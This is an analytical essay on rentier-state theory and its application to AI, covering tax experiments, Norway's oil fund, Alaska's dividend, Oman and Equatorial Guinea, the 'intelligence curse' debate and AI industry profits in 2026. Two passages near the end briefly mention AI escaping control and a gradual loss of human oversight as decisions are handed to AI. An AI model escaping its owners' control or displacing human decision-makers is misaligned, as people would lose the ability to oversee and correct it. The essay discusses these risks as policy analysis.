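According to the theory, people who pay no taxes ask less of their government. Cross-country data are a poor test of this, because governments choose whom to tax. Experiments can avoid this problem by choosing at random who is taxed.

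For *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Jonathan Weigel studied a property tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The provincial government sent collectors door to door to register properties and collect the tax in neighbourhoods that Weigel picked at random from 356. Hardly anyone had paid the tax before. In the neighbourhoods with collectors, 11.6% of owners paid, compared with 0.1% in the others. Residents visited by the campaign were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of roughly 31%.

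This is the best evidence for the theory, because the taxes were real and people spent time and money to take part. But nearly nine in ten owners in the taxed neighbourhoods paid nothing, so paying can't fully explain why people took part. A collector's visit may have persuaded them that the government was able to act and so was worth talking to. Officials can also listen to complaints at a meeting and then ignore them.

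Laura Paler compared the political effects of taxes and windfalls in Blora, a district of Java that expected money from a nearby oilfield. *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013) used a public awareness campaign to lead some of its nearly 1,900 participants to think of the district's budget as their own taxes, and others to think of it as a windfall. The tax group was more willing to monitor the budget and to take political action against the incumbent, but the difference narrowed when people also learned how the government had been spending the money. Ignorance of the budget may therefore explain some of the political inaction in oil states, and a free press could remedy that ignorance without any new tax. The study's main weakness is that one short campaign cannot reproduce years of paying taxes.

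In an experiment in Ghana and Uganda, De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2019) told people about public money that came from oil, foreign aid or taxes, and then measured their willingness to hold the government to account for it. People were equally willing whatever the source. This supports Okruhlik's observation that Saudis regarded oil-funded services as a right. It is weaker evidence about taxation itself, since hearing that money came from taxes is much milder than having to pay them.

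Together, the experiments suggest that taxing people can bring them into contact with the state, but that untaxed people also care about public money, at least if they know about it. Rentier theory depends on untaxed people caring much less than this.

Another way to test the theory is to look at what officials do with the money. *The Political Resource Curse* (2013), by Fernanda Brollo and colleagues, compares small Brazilian towns that are much alike but receive different amounts from the federal government. Federal payments jump when a town's population passes certain thresholds, one of them just below 10,200, so a town slightly above a threshold gets far more than one slightly below it. The federal government also audited towns chosen by lottery, which provided a measure of corruption.

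A 10% increase in transfers made corruption about 5 percentage points more common, by the broader of two measures. Mayors became more likely to win re-election, and their challengers were less educated. Mayors can steal more and still win because voters see the services but not the theft. For example, a mayor with a budget of 10 million who steals 1 million delivers 9 million in services. With 12 million, the mayor can steal 2.5 million and still deliver 9.5 million, so services improve even though the theft more than doubles.

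These transfers came from other Brazilians' taxes, so they were not external rent. The study also covers only small towns, and some officials may have raised their population estimates slightly to pass the cutoff. But the result, which comes from a democracy with regular elections, fits the theory's claim that unearned money weakens voters' control.

The prospect of money can have an effect even if the money doesn't arrive. Masi and Ricciuti describe a study of São Tomé, an island state that announced an oil discovery in the late 1990s. Perceived corruption there rose by almost 10% relative to Cape Verde, a similar country without oil.

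Brollo and her colleagues studied the effect of having more money, while Luis Martínez compared two sources of it in *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (2023). Colombian municipalities receive oil royalties, which move with the world price, and collect a property tax, which brings in more when the authorities update their records of land and building values. Extra tax revenue improved local services, such as schooling and clean water. The same amount in royalties improved them much less, and royalties made it more likely that watchdogs would punish local officials for misconduct.

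The comparison is close to a good test of the theory, but royalties and property tax differ in other ways. Rules limited how towns could spend royalties, and oil prices swing too much for a mayor to plan around them. Property tax also falls on owners of land and buildings, who have more influence over a mayor than the average resident. Officials might have provided better services because these residents own property as much as because they pay tax.

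### Officials and owners in the same data

The evidence that oil money helps autocrats stay in power is fairly strong, at least for the period since the 1970s. There is less reason to think that it turns established democracies into autocracies, or that it helps autocrats mainly by keeping taxes low. These findings don't show whether the autocrats could also make the owners of private companies do what they wanted.

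Democracy scores record how a country chooses its leaders and how far other institutions restrain them, not whether officials dominate capital owners. A country's score may not change when its president confiscates an oil magnate's company, and a government that does whatever three large companies ask can still score as a full democracy. Guriev, Paltseva and their colleagues measure the balance between officials and owners more directly, by counting expropriations of foreign oil companies and estimating how the two sides split the rent. Few researchers have done anything similar for domestic owners.

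Owners' power over officials would be hard to measure, because officials create some owners' wealth, as Gulf governments did with import licences. Malik (2017) argues in *Rethinking the Rentier Curse* that research on the Middle East has neglected such rents, which North African governments have also given to well-connected businesses in return for support. An importer whose income depends on a restriction can lose everything when a minister lifts it, but a dataset would show rich private owners paying low taxes, which could be mistaken for the power of capital.

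Malik's argument also complicates the comparison between countries with and without oil. Jordan has almost no oil, but it received large amounts of foreign aid, and Jordanians working abroad sent home money worth about a fifth of GDP. Much of this money came from Gulf governments and employers, so it rose and fell with the oil price. In the usual test, Jordan counts as a country without oil. If aid helped its monarchy as oil helped its neighbours, the test underestimates how much outside money helps rulers.

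## Why some rent-funded governments share the money: Norway, Alaska, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Two autocrats can be equally secure and still treat their people very differently. Oman's sultan used oil money to build schools and clinics across the country, while the president of Equatorial Guinea, who had about as much per head, kept most of it within a small circle. Elected governments have shared oil money too. Norway saves it in a national fund, and Alaska pays some of it directly to residents. Plans for public AI funds borrow from both, and a US Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), cites Alaska's fund as a precedent. How well such plans would work depends partly on why officials in these places shared the money.

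### Norway

The American company Phillips found Norway's first big oilfield in 1969. After oil prices quadrupled, parliament added a special tax on petroleum profits in 1975 and applied it to fields that companies had already developed. The companies stayed even though parliament had changed their terms by law, as in Vernon's obsolescing bargain.

The combined tax rate is now 78%, according to Norskpetroleum.no's *The petroleum tax system*. A company with 100 kroner of profit first pays the ordinary company tax of 22%, or 22 kroner. It then pays a special tax of 71.8% on the remaining 78 kroner, which comes to 56 kroner and leaves the company with 22.

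Companies keep investing because the state also carries most of the cost. They can deduct an investment from the special tax base in the year they make it, and if they make a loss, the treasury refunds the special-tax value of that loss the following year. Suppose, to simplify, that a single 78% tax worked this way. A company that invested 100 million kroner would save 78 million in tax, so it would put up only 22 million of its own. If the field then brought in 150 million, the company would keep 33 million after tax, a 50% return on its own money and the same return it would have earned without the tax.

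To tax profit effectively, a government needs to know how large the profit is. In Norway, a state council sets a "norm price" for oil for tax purposes instead of relying on the prices that companies post, so a company can't shrink its taxable profit by selling oil cheaply to its own refinery.

The state also owns stakes in individual fields and pipelines, paying its share of the costs and taking the same share of the income. Petoro, the state company that manages these stakes, says they cover about 30% of the country's oil and gas reserves. The stakes are worth 1.41 trillion kroner, or 150 billion dollars, according to Offshore Engineer's *Norwegian Oil Licenses Value at $150b*. Oil companies run the fields. The state owns 67% of the largest, Equinor, but governments have mostly left its commercial decisions to its managers.

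The Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026) estimates that the state will receive 686 billion kroner from petroleum in 2026, and that the industry will invest about 283 billion. The ministry expects investment to fall in the next few years because too few new projects are replacing the large ones that are finishing. But companies have worked under very high tax rates for decades, which suggests that a government doesn't have to leave owners most of the rent to keep them in business.

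Owners still have some influence when they have money left to withhold. When oil prices collapsed in 2020 and companies were about to postpone projects, Norway's parliament temporarily let them deduct 124 kroner from the special tax base for every 100 they invested. At 2020 rates, that saved them 69 kroner in special tax and another 22 in ordinary tax over six years, which left them paying about 9 kroner themselves. They would keep 22 of every 100 kroner the field later earned, so even some projects that lost money before tax could make money after it.

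Investors in finished pipelines did much worse. Foreign pension funds and insurers bought into Norway's gas pipelines in 2011 and 2012. In 2013 the government cut the fees for future shipments by as much as 90%. Norway's courts were highly independent, but the Supreme Court upheld the cut in 2018, which let officials take the quasi-rent.

The Norwegian state puts its petroleum income into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests abroad. The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, or nearly 4 million for each resident, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Since 2001 a spending rule has limited average withdrawals over time to the fund's expected return after inflation. Officials first estimated this return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% from the 2018 budget, as the Norwegian government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*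 shows. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) reports that the government proposed to spend 608.4 billion kroner in 2027, or 2.7% of the fund. A budget deal in November added 7.4 billion.

The rule is a political agreement, and any majority in parliament could abandon it. Parliament went well above 3% during the pandemic in 2020. The rule keeps oil money to only about a quarter of government spending. Taxes on wages, purchases and non-oil businesses pay for most of the rest, so Norwegian officials need their taxpayers in a way that Kuwaiti officials do not.

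The usual explanation for Norway's success is that it had good institutions before it had oil. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom The Intelligence Curse quotes, points out that the country had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905. It also had a capable civil service with little corruption, working courts and a press that scrutinized them. Officials could therefore audit an oil company, and voters could remove officials who stole or wasted the proceeds. This explanation fits Masi and Ricciuti's finding that oil did no detectable harm in countries that were already highly democratic.

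### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's largest oilfield lies on state land, so the state collects royalties as well as taxes. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund whose principal politicians cannot spend. The fund has paid an annual dividend since 1982. Under the statute, officials add up the fund's net income over five years, take 21% of the total and divide half of that equally among residents, including children. If the fund earned 3 billion dollars a year for five years, the total would be 15 billion and the dividend pool would be 1.575 billion, or 2,500 dollars for each of 630,000 recipients.

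Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the dividend, hoped it would give residents a personal reason to defend the fund from politicians, and for a long time it did. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and 83% said no.

The defence failed when the state ran out of other money. Alaska had abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no state sales tax, so the collapse in oil prices after 2014 left a very large budget deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money set aside for the dividend, and residents received 1,022 dollars instead of the roughly 2,050 the formula would have given them. A state senator and two former legislators sued. In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the 1976 amendment does not exempt the dividend from the ordinary budget process, so the legislature has to appropriate the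 money every year and the governor may veto it.

The formula is still in the statute, but legislators have not followed it since. The Senate bill lists payments of 3,284 dollars in 2022, 1,312 in 2023, 1,702 in 2024 and 1,000 in 2025. The first dividend, in 1982, was also 1,000 dollars, which bought about three times as much then as it did in 2025.

Voters punished the politicians who cut their payments. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising full dividends and back pay for the earlier cuts. But full dividends were expensive. In 2019 Dunleavy vetoed large sums for the state university and other services, which provoked a campaign to recall him, and the legislature never approved the dividends he had promised. The people who receive the dividend also use the schools and ferries, so they disagree about how much of the fund's income to pay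 out. Hammond's scheme seems to have given enough voters a reason to defend the dividend that some payment continues, without giving them a right to a particular amount.

The dividend also did not turn Alaskans against the oil companies. In 2014 and again in 2020 they rejected ballot measures that would have raised oil taxes, after campaigns in which the industry outspent its opponents many times over. Higher taxes might have eased the pressure on the dividend, but many voters evidently worried more that companies would drill less and jobs would disappear. Such worries give capital structural power over voters as well as officials.

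### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oman shared its resource income under an absolute monarch, so neither democracy nor a legal claim to a dividend can explain why it did. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country received slightly more than 8,000 dollars of resource rents per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109, still above the sub-Saharan average of 89.

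The comparison is a little unfair to Equatorial Guinea. Oman began exporting oil in 1967, but Equatorial Guinea's first big field started up only in the mid-1990s, so for most of those four decades its government had hardly any oil money to share. The measures also differ. Infant mortality leaves out children who die after their first birthday, so if Eibl and Hertog's labels are right, the true gap in 2010 was even wider than the reported one.

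Oman's history is better evidence, because the same country had oil under a ruler who refused to share the money. Sultan Said's budget for 1968 gave 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He thought schools bred rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." Rebels in the southern region of Dhofar had taken up arms in 1965, and their main complaint was that the country stayed poor while oil money came in. By 1968 they were openly Marxist and wanted to take over the whole country. In 1970 a second group attacked army posts in the north, and British officials began to fear that the government would fall. That July the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British help.

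Qaboos and his British advisers believed that only development would stop a revolution. Government spending more than doubled by 1971, from 20.6 million to 46 million rials, and rose another 70% the next year. Pupil numbers rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 to 68 by 1973. Qaboos also kept arming, and in 1975 he spent 45% of a far larger budget on defence and security. He could pay for both soldiers and schools, whereas a poor government facing the same revolt would have had to choose. By 1976 he had defeated the rebels.

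In Equatorial Guinea the danger to the ruler came from relatives and hired soldiers. Teodoro Obiang took power in 1979 by overthrowing his uncle, and the best-known plot against him, in 2004, involved a few dozen foreign mercenaries. Village clinics don't protect a ruler from such coups, but he can deal with the threat by paying off his relatives and hiring loyal guards. Also in 2004, US Senate investigators found that Riggs Bank in Washington had held as much as 700 million dollars for Obiang's government, its officials and his family.

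To test whether the explanation holds more widely, Eibl and Hertog used a version of Masi and Ricciuti's method to compare countries where a mass movement was seriously trying to take over the central government with countries that had no such movement. In oil-rich states that faced one, secondary school enrolment over the next 15 years was on average 15 percentage points higher than in the comparison group, and access to health care and basic schooling became more equal. Similar movements brought no consistent improvement in states without much oil. Separatist movements in oil-rich states didn't either, presumably because better public services don't satisfy people who want their own country.

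The enrolment result rests on only nine oil-rich countries, and revolts don't break out at random. The welfare gains appeared only where the movement was left-wing. The comparison groups also included countries without oil, so the study doesn't show whether unthreatened oil rulers neglect their people more than other autocrats do. Still, the timing in Oman and the pattern elsewhere suggest that rulers shared because they were afraid. Repression also rose, so growing kindness is an unlikely explanation.

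### Votes, dividends and fear

Prior democracy best explains why Norway shared its oil money, but it can't by itself explain why Oman did. Oman's government feared revolt, which was not an imminent threat in Norway in the 1970s and had little to do with policy there. The two explanations may still be connected. Eibl and Hertog cite research which found that threats from the left had pushed European elites to expand welfare before the Second World War and during the Cold War. Some of the institutions that protected Norwegians from an oil curse may therefore date from a time when Norway's elites were frightened.

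Organised recipients look like the weakest of the three protections. Alaskans had votes, courts and 34 years of uninterrupted dividends, and Walker still cut the payment. Where recipients can't vote a government out, officials can let the payment lose its value. Iran began paying nearly all its citizens a monthly sum in 2010, and by the end of the decade inflation had wiped out most of its value. Small payments may even endanger the government that makes them. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that transferring a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while transferring a small share can trigger it.

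The Intelligence Curse objects that a regime that buys off its people after a threat can always return to repression. Oman has not done so, although its rebels were gone by the late 1970s. Eibl and Hertog think welfare programmes last because cancelling them would give opponents a cause to rally around. If so, regimes keep the programmes because they still fear unrest. When protests reached Oman in 2011, Qaboos promised 50,000 government jobs within days.

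Omanis got their schools because their rulers feared a revolt. The government did not need them for revenue, and it could hire foreigners for most of the work. That reason for sharing would disappear if AI made revolts easy to detect and suppress. Norwegians can vote, but their government also needs their taxes, so it is hard to tell how well the vote alone would protect them. Alaska is a better test, since the state has lived mostly on oil and investment income for over forty years and needs little tax from its residents. They can still vote out a governor, but Alaska's officials could not have cancelled elections, because the state belongs to a larger democracy whose courts and constitution protect the vote.

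## From oil to AI: the intelligence curse and its critics, 2024 to 2026

An oil state needs few of its citizens to run its main industry, but the rest can still do other paid work. Between December 2024 and April 2025, several writers argued that AI could take away that work, which would give governments even less reason to look after people than oil-rich rulers have had.

### How the argument developed

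In an essay of 28 December 2024, Rudolf Laine argued that money will still matter after companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI). At present, it is surprisingly hard to buy talent. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX and had more money for it during most of its history, yet SpaceX is far ahead. The best engineers are hard to identify, and many won't work for the highest bidder. With AGI, anyone with enough chips could run a thousand copies of a brilliant engineer, so capital would buy results directly. People who live by their work would lose the main thing they can withhold from an employer or a government.

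Laine mainly feared a static society, in which whoever owned capital when AI arrived would stay on top for good. Poverty was a lesser concern, since a government could pay everyone an income from AI wealth.

In January 2025, Luke Drago's *The Intelligence Curse* named the problem and compared it to the resource curse. He argued that AGI would resemble oil because developing it takes a great deal of capital, a few companies and states would control it, and whoever lived on the proceeds would not need people for revenue. That April, Drago and Laine expanded the argument into a series of the same name.

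The argument begins with companies replacing workers with AI. In Drago's example, a firm can run an AI analyst for 10,000 dollars a year, at least 80% less than a human costs, so it stops hiring graduates and later dismisses more senior staff. Wages fall, and so does the income tax that most governments rely on. The state turns to taxes on the companies that build and use AI. Teaching people and keeping them healthy no longer brings in revenue, so the state spends the money on whatever helps those companies grow. Many parents would still prefer a human teacher, but nobody in power would have a financial reason to fund the school.

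Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one in oil states. Their rulers need people to staff the wells and the ministries, and they know that the oil may run out or lose its value, which is why Saudi Arabia is trying to build other industries. A state living on AI would need fewer people as the technology improved, and its AI would never run out.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in the same month as Drago's essay. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people to function, and they cite Beblawi and Luciani's rentier states to show what happens when a government needs its people less. If AI did most of the work, much of the tax revenue would come from AI profits, and rich democracies might also serve their citizens less well.

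Kulveit and colleagues also see a danger in the obvious remedy, which is for the state to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. People who used to fund the government would then depend on it for their living. Gulf governments have had this kind of leverage over their citizens for decades, although Saudis who saw their benefits as a right resisted cuts.

By March 2026 the comparison had extended to tax policy. *Position* argues that governments should pass a "token tax", a charge on the use of AI models, before they lose all incentive to help citizens. But its revenue would not depend on citizens' work either, so the tax would make the state more of a rentier. The tax would protect citizens only if the law also committed the money to them, and later legislators could ignore that commitment, as Alaska's legislators did with the dividend formula.

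### Warning signs in government revenue

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. According to The Intelligence Curse, taxes on company profits supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Drago's earlier essay gives 6.5% for the United States. Oil supplies about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Drago and Laine write that the curse is taking hold when a rich country's revenue looks more like that of these three countries than like the OECD average.

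Norway and Congo are almost level on this measure, yet Norway has among the highest living standards in the world and Congo is among the five poorest countries. A share of about a third is therefore a poor guide to how a government treats its people. Corporate tax is also a poor measure of income from AI, because it includes taxes on supermarkets and banks, which need human customers and mostly human staff, and leaves out the income tax that an AI company's engineers pay on their shares. A better measure would be how much revenue the treasury would lose if residents stopped working.

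The series does not settle who would receive the rent. Drago and Laine expect states to tax AI companies more as the companies grow. They also call the companies "the new rentiers", which would sell AI to every business and government, take over other industries, and gain economic power that only states have had before. Both can happen if profits are large enough, but taxes reduce what shareholders keep. If the companies make 100 billion dollars, the owners are the main rentiers if the tax is 20 billion, and the state is if the tax is 80 billion. The series mostly treats states and companies together as "powerful actors", which makes sense if the question is what happens to everyone else, but doesn't help predict what happens when a finance minister and a chief executive disagree.

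### A budget with and without oil

A simple budget shows where the comparison with oil holds:

R = tY(g) + N

R is the government's revenue, and g is what it spends on people, for example on schools. Y(g) is the taxable income that people earn as a result, and t is the tax rate. N is rent that the treasury receives without taxing residents' earnings.

Suppose the tax rate is 20%, and that spending 10 on schooling raises people's taxable income by 60 over their working lives, in today's money. The treasury gets back 12, a gain of 2. If the government also receives 100 from oil, it still gets back 12 for the 10 it spends on schooling. A ruler who cared only about revenue would build the same schools with or without oil. In this example, better schools earn the government more money, although Drago and Laine write of rentier states that "Building better schools doesn't earn them more money".

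So oil money must discourage schooling in some other way, perhaps because the government stops bothering to tax. If oil lets a ruler cut the tax rate from 20% to 5% to avoid the work and resentment that taxes cause, the same schooling returns only 3. Luciani's allocation states fit this pattern, as did nineteenth-century Peru. In the online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, a reply from the authors' side quotes the sociologist Miguel Centeno on how income from guano, the seabird droppings that Peru sold as fertiliser, let the government abolish a regressive tax in 1855 and put off modernising its finances.

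A ruler might also neglect schools out of fear. Suppose educated people are more likely to organise, so that building a school raises the ruler's chance of losing office by one percentage point. If the office is worth 100 to the ruler, the expected loss is 1, which is less than the gain of 2, so the school is still worth building. If oil makes the office worth 1,000, the expected loss is 10 and the school is no longer worth building. Oman's Sultan Said reasoned much like this. But if schools make a revolt less likely, as his son believed, oil gives the ruler a stronger reason to build them, because the office is worth more.

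AI that replaces workers directly lowers the government's return on schooling. If wages collapse, the same schooling, which costs the government 10, might raise taxable income by only 5 and return 1 in tax, a loss of 9. This would happen even if the state received no rent. On this point, the argument for an intelligence curse is stronger than the resource-curse argument Drago and Laine based it on.

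The government might still support its people. A ruler whose office was worth 10,000 would accept losing 9 on a school or a cash payment that made overthrow one percentage point less likely. Drago and Laine say that governments care about people first for the financial return and second because people can vote or threaten revolt. Their conclusion therefore also requires that people lose their political power along with their wages. They and Kulveit's group argue that in autocracies, AI surveillance and automated security forces would make revolt hopeless.

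The argument also depends on AI replacing workers. If AI instead made an educated worker twice as productive, the same schooling might return 24 rather than 12, and the government would have more reason to pay for it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of expert views, describes optimists who expect AI to take over parts of many jobs without causing widespread unemployment. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate a path on which wages rise at first and collapse shortly before AI can do everything, so both sides are right for a while. Governments might cut spending on schools before the collapse, because schooling takes decades to pay off. If officials expected today's pupils to earn normal wages for only a quarter of their careers, the expected return would already fall from 12 to about 3.

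The budget is also a way to judge remedies. Drago and Laine want companies to build AI that makes people more productive, which would raise the return on schooling. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes making AI available to everyone. That would spread power more widely, but it might do little for wages, because an AI that does accounting gives an accountant nothing new to sell if every client has the same one.

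In an oil state, most of N comes from wells that the government owns or can easily tax. If N comes from private AI companies, officials may have to earn it. Spending 10 on power lines for data centres might bring in 30 in tax, while spending 10 on schools brings in 1. Officials would then attend to companies for the same reason they neglect citizens, which is how much revenue each brings in. Bates and Lien's king was similarly attentive to the merchant who could leave.

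### Carvalho's deal between the government and the AI companies

Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, looks most closely at this bargain in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He presents it as part of an unlikely worst case and does not compare it to oil. The main version assumes that the leading companies have a "moat", meaning rivals cannot easily catch up.

Governments want to grow their economies and stay ahead of China, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. The companies expand into other industries and gain power over their customers. Once a business has dismissed its staff and reorganised around AI, its supplier can raise the price and take much of the profit, as Hart's coal mine could with the power plant. Income tax falls just as more people need benefits. The government has to "strike a deal" with the AI companies to tax capital instead,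 and in return they gain significant power over what the government pays for.

In this account, officials get the money but lose some control over how to spend it. But Carvalho also describes a government that funds the companies, guards their models against spies, and decides which may compete. A company that depends on exemptions can lose them, just as a Kuwaiti merchant can lose an import licence. Carvalho expects the boundary between the state and the industry to disappear, so the outcome might be closer to Abu Dhabi, where the leading officials are also leading owners, than to a victory for either side.

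Governments without their own AI companies would do much worse. They would lose income tax when foreign AI replaced workers, and they would struggle to tax that AI. A company can place its patents and software in a tax haven and have its local subsidiary pay to use them, which leaves hardly any profit in the country where the customers are. Carvalho recommends that other democracies build their own AI systems, partly to secure a tax base.

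Even the home government might have less to tax than it expected. A family that owns a car factory now pays tax on the profits, the wages and much of what it buys. If it converted the factory to make robots, and the robots grew its food and cleaned its house, no money would change hands and the government would collect almost nothing. A whole economy of such families is far-fetched, since even they would need land, chips and electricity. The government could tax the land, which nobody can hide or move abroad.

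Carvalho's other remedies target owners more than officials. Competition authorities would consider how much of the economy one person controls, as well as market shares. Someone with 51% of a holding company can use it to buy 51% of ten others, then use those to buy a hundred more, and so control far more than they have paid for. Carvalho also suggests choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its council, so that ordinary citizens could defend their interests against a narrow elite connected to the AI industry.

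### Would AI companies earn a lasting rent?

Some readers of Drago's first essay doubted that AI could create rentiers. An oilfield keeps most of its value while the owner does nothing, but a company with the best AI model has to keep building better ones or lose its customers to a competitor that does. Suppose the company earns 100 billion dollars, spends 30 billion on running its models and needs 65 billion to build the next one. A government could take at most 5 billion of the 70 billion margin, which looks like rent, without leaving the company too little to build that model.

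In his essay, Drago predicted that the same few companies would probably control each new generation of models. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the same three companies could lead for twenty years and spend nearly everything they earned on staying ahead.

Carvalho took the possibility of cheap AI more seriously after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025 that anyone could download and adapt. If small firms and individuals could run AGI on their own computers, the companies that built the models would have little market power. Profits might go to whoever sold the most popular applications, as they went to Google and Amazon rather than the makers of network equipment in the internet boom. But governments might restrict powerful AI for security reasons, which would protect the leading companies from competition. Officials would then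 have created the rent, and could threaten to take it away by letting rivals in.

Competition would not restore wages. In the budget, it makes N small while schooling still returns only 1, so the government has neither rent to share nor a financial reason to invest in people. Some of the gains would reach consumers as lower prices. Drago and Laine also expect the owners of land and energy to do well, because AI needs both. If much of the rent went to them, officials would be in a stronger position than Carvalho suggests, because a landlord, like an oil company with a finished pipeline, can't threaten to leave.

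### Norway, Congo and the evidence from oil

The April 2025 series *The Intelligence Curse* contrasts Norway with Congo. One reader objected that the countries differ in too many other ways to show that good institutions prevent a resource curse. The objection is fair, because Congo's poverty has a great deal to do with colonial rule, dictatorship and war, and its minerals are only part of that history.

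The reply drew on the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argued in 1997 that a state's institutions form around its source of revenue. Countries that depend on the same export should therefore come to resemble each other, except where a capable state existed first, as in Norway. The reply added Latin American cases. By 1900, nitrate and iodine supplied half of Chile's government revenue, and Centeno argues that this let the state grow without confronting the country's inequality.

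These cases support the idea that easy revenue weakens tax systems. They are less useful for predicting what AI would do to a rich democracy, because Peru and Chile had weak tax systems before the guano and nitrate revenue arrived. The worldwide data on oil have the same limit, because their clearest results are about autocracies. Drago and Laine accept that democracies that already worked well have mostly escaped the resource curse, but they doubt that enough countries can follow Norway's path.

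### Voters who don't work

Retired people are the clearest counterexample to the claim that governments neglect people who bring in no revenue. Carvalho reports that poverty among older Americans fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000, and cites research that credits the whole fall to higher Social Security benefits. The government could expect little future tax from people in their seventies, but they could vote, and younger workers expected to need the same pensions later. If AI put most people out of work, most voters would have the same interest in generous payments.

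Drago and Laine would reply that elections themselves depend on people's economic importance. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out the reasoning: national power requires a strong economy, a strong economy benefits from educated and fairly independent workers, and such people demand democracy once they are powerful enough. If a country could be powerful without such workers, its government would lose less by restricting the vote. This plausibly explains how some democracies began, but it is less convincing as a prediction that existing ones would end, because voters and courts could resist while they still had power, and officials in a democracy owe their positions to its rules.

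The Intelligence Curse adds that a country spending its AI revenue on its citizens could fall behind a rival spending it on more AI. But supporting citizens would take a smaller share of national income as the economy grew. If AI raised that income from 100 to 1,000, supporting everyone at today's standard would take at most a tenth of it. The United States already spends more than a tenth of its GDP on pensions and public health care, and it still leads in AI. Drago and Laine answer that rivalry has no natural stopping point, however rich the rivals are. That is a serious worry in a war, when a government may decide that it cannot spare even a tenth.

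### If officials and owners lose control

Another reader of the series thought AI-assisted coups, propaganda and lobbying were more urgent dangers than the loss of wages, which would change politics slowly. The authors replied that coups and lobbying become easier as people lose their economic role. The PDVSA strike in Venezuela shows how workers can resist a government by withholding their labour, although Chávez survived it. But someone could use AI to attempt a coup while nearly everyone still had a job, so protecting wages would not be enough to prevent it.

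The reader who had objected to the use of Norway and Congo also doubted that anyone would control the AI, because systems able to run the whole economy could also run its weapons factories, and developers understand little about how such systems work inside. The authors agreed that AI could escape control, but argued that the intelligence curse is still worth preventing in case AI stays under control. They assume that companies and governments will mostly succeed in building AI that follows its owners' instructions.

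Kulveit and colleagues describe a less dramatic failure. Officials and executives might each hand decisions to AI because competitors who did so were faster, until the people nominally in charge could no longer follow what their own organisations were doing. Even if a minister owned every share in an AI company and all its engineers were loyal, neither the minister nor the engineers might then be able to decide what the company did next.

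## How much AI income a state can tax

Officials can live on AI income only if AI companies earn large profits and the officials' own country can tax those profits. In late 2026, the largest profits that clearly came from AI went to a company that sells chips. AI model developers were only beginning to cover their costs.

### Profits in chips, data centres, models and applications

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. In the three months to 25 October 2026, it made a net profit of 65.3 billion dollars on sales of 115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). For every 100 dollars of sales, Nvidia spent about 25 on making its products and kept 56 after all other costs and taxes. Much of this profit is probably rent, because the company would keep making chips for a far smaller profit,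 though part of it may reward earlier research that could have failed.

The largest cloud companies bought 60.1 billion dollars' worth of Nvidia's data-centre products in the third quarter of Nvidia's 2027 fiscal year, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts chips and other equipment at about 80% of the cost of a data centre, so much of the money invested in data centres goes to chipmakers. Anyone with enough capital can order the same chips, so competition should eventually push the return on a data centre down to a normal level. Owners might earn a lasting rent where grid connections are scarce, unless the landowner or the power company takes that rent by charging them more.

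Among model developers, the best evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and published its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that the company made an operating loss of 693 million dollars in the first half of the year. Its net loss was 80.7 billion, but 72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares. Its operating margin, excluding the shares it gives to employees and some donations, rose from minus 13% in the first quarter to 19% in the second, when it had revenue of 11.6 billion dollars and spent 5.6 billion on computing.

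Anthropic may therefore become very profitable, but it has already committed much of its future revenue. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing capacity, and Anthropic must pay about 70% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. The money will go to cloud companies and, through them, to chipmakers.

Profits from applications, such as AI tools for lawyers or hospitals, are harder to measure because many sellers don't report them separately. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for users. Companies in that position could take more of the profit later.

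### How long the profits might last

A lead in AI loses its value quickly. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, reports that developers replace their models about every 18 months and that the most advanced chips become obsolete in two to three years.

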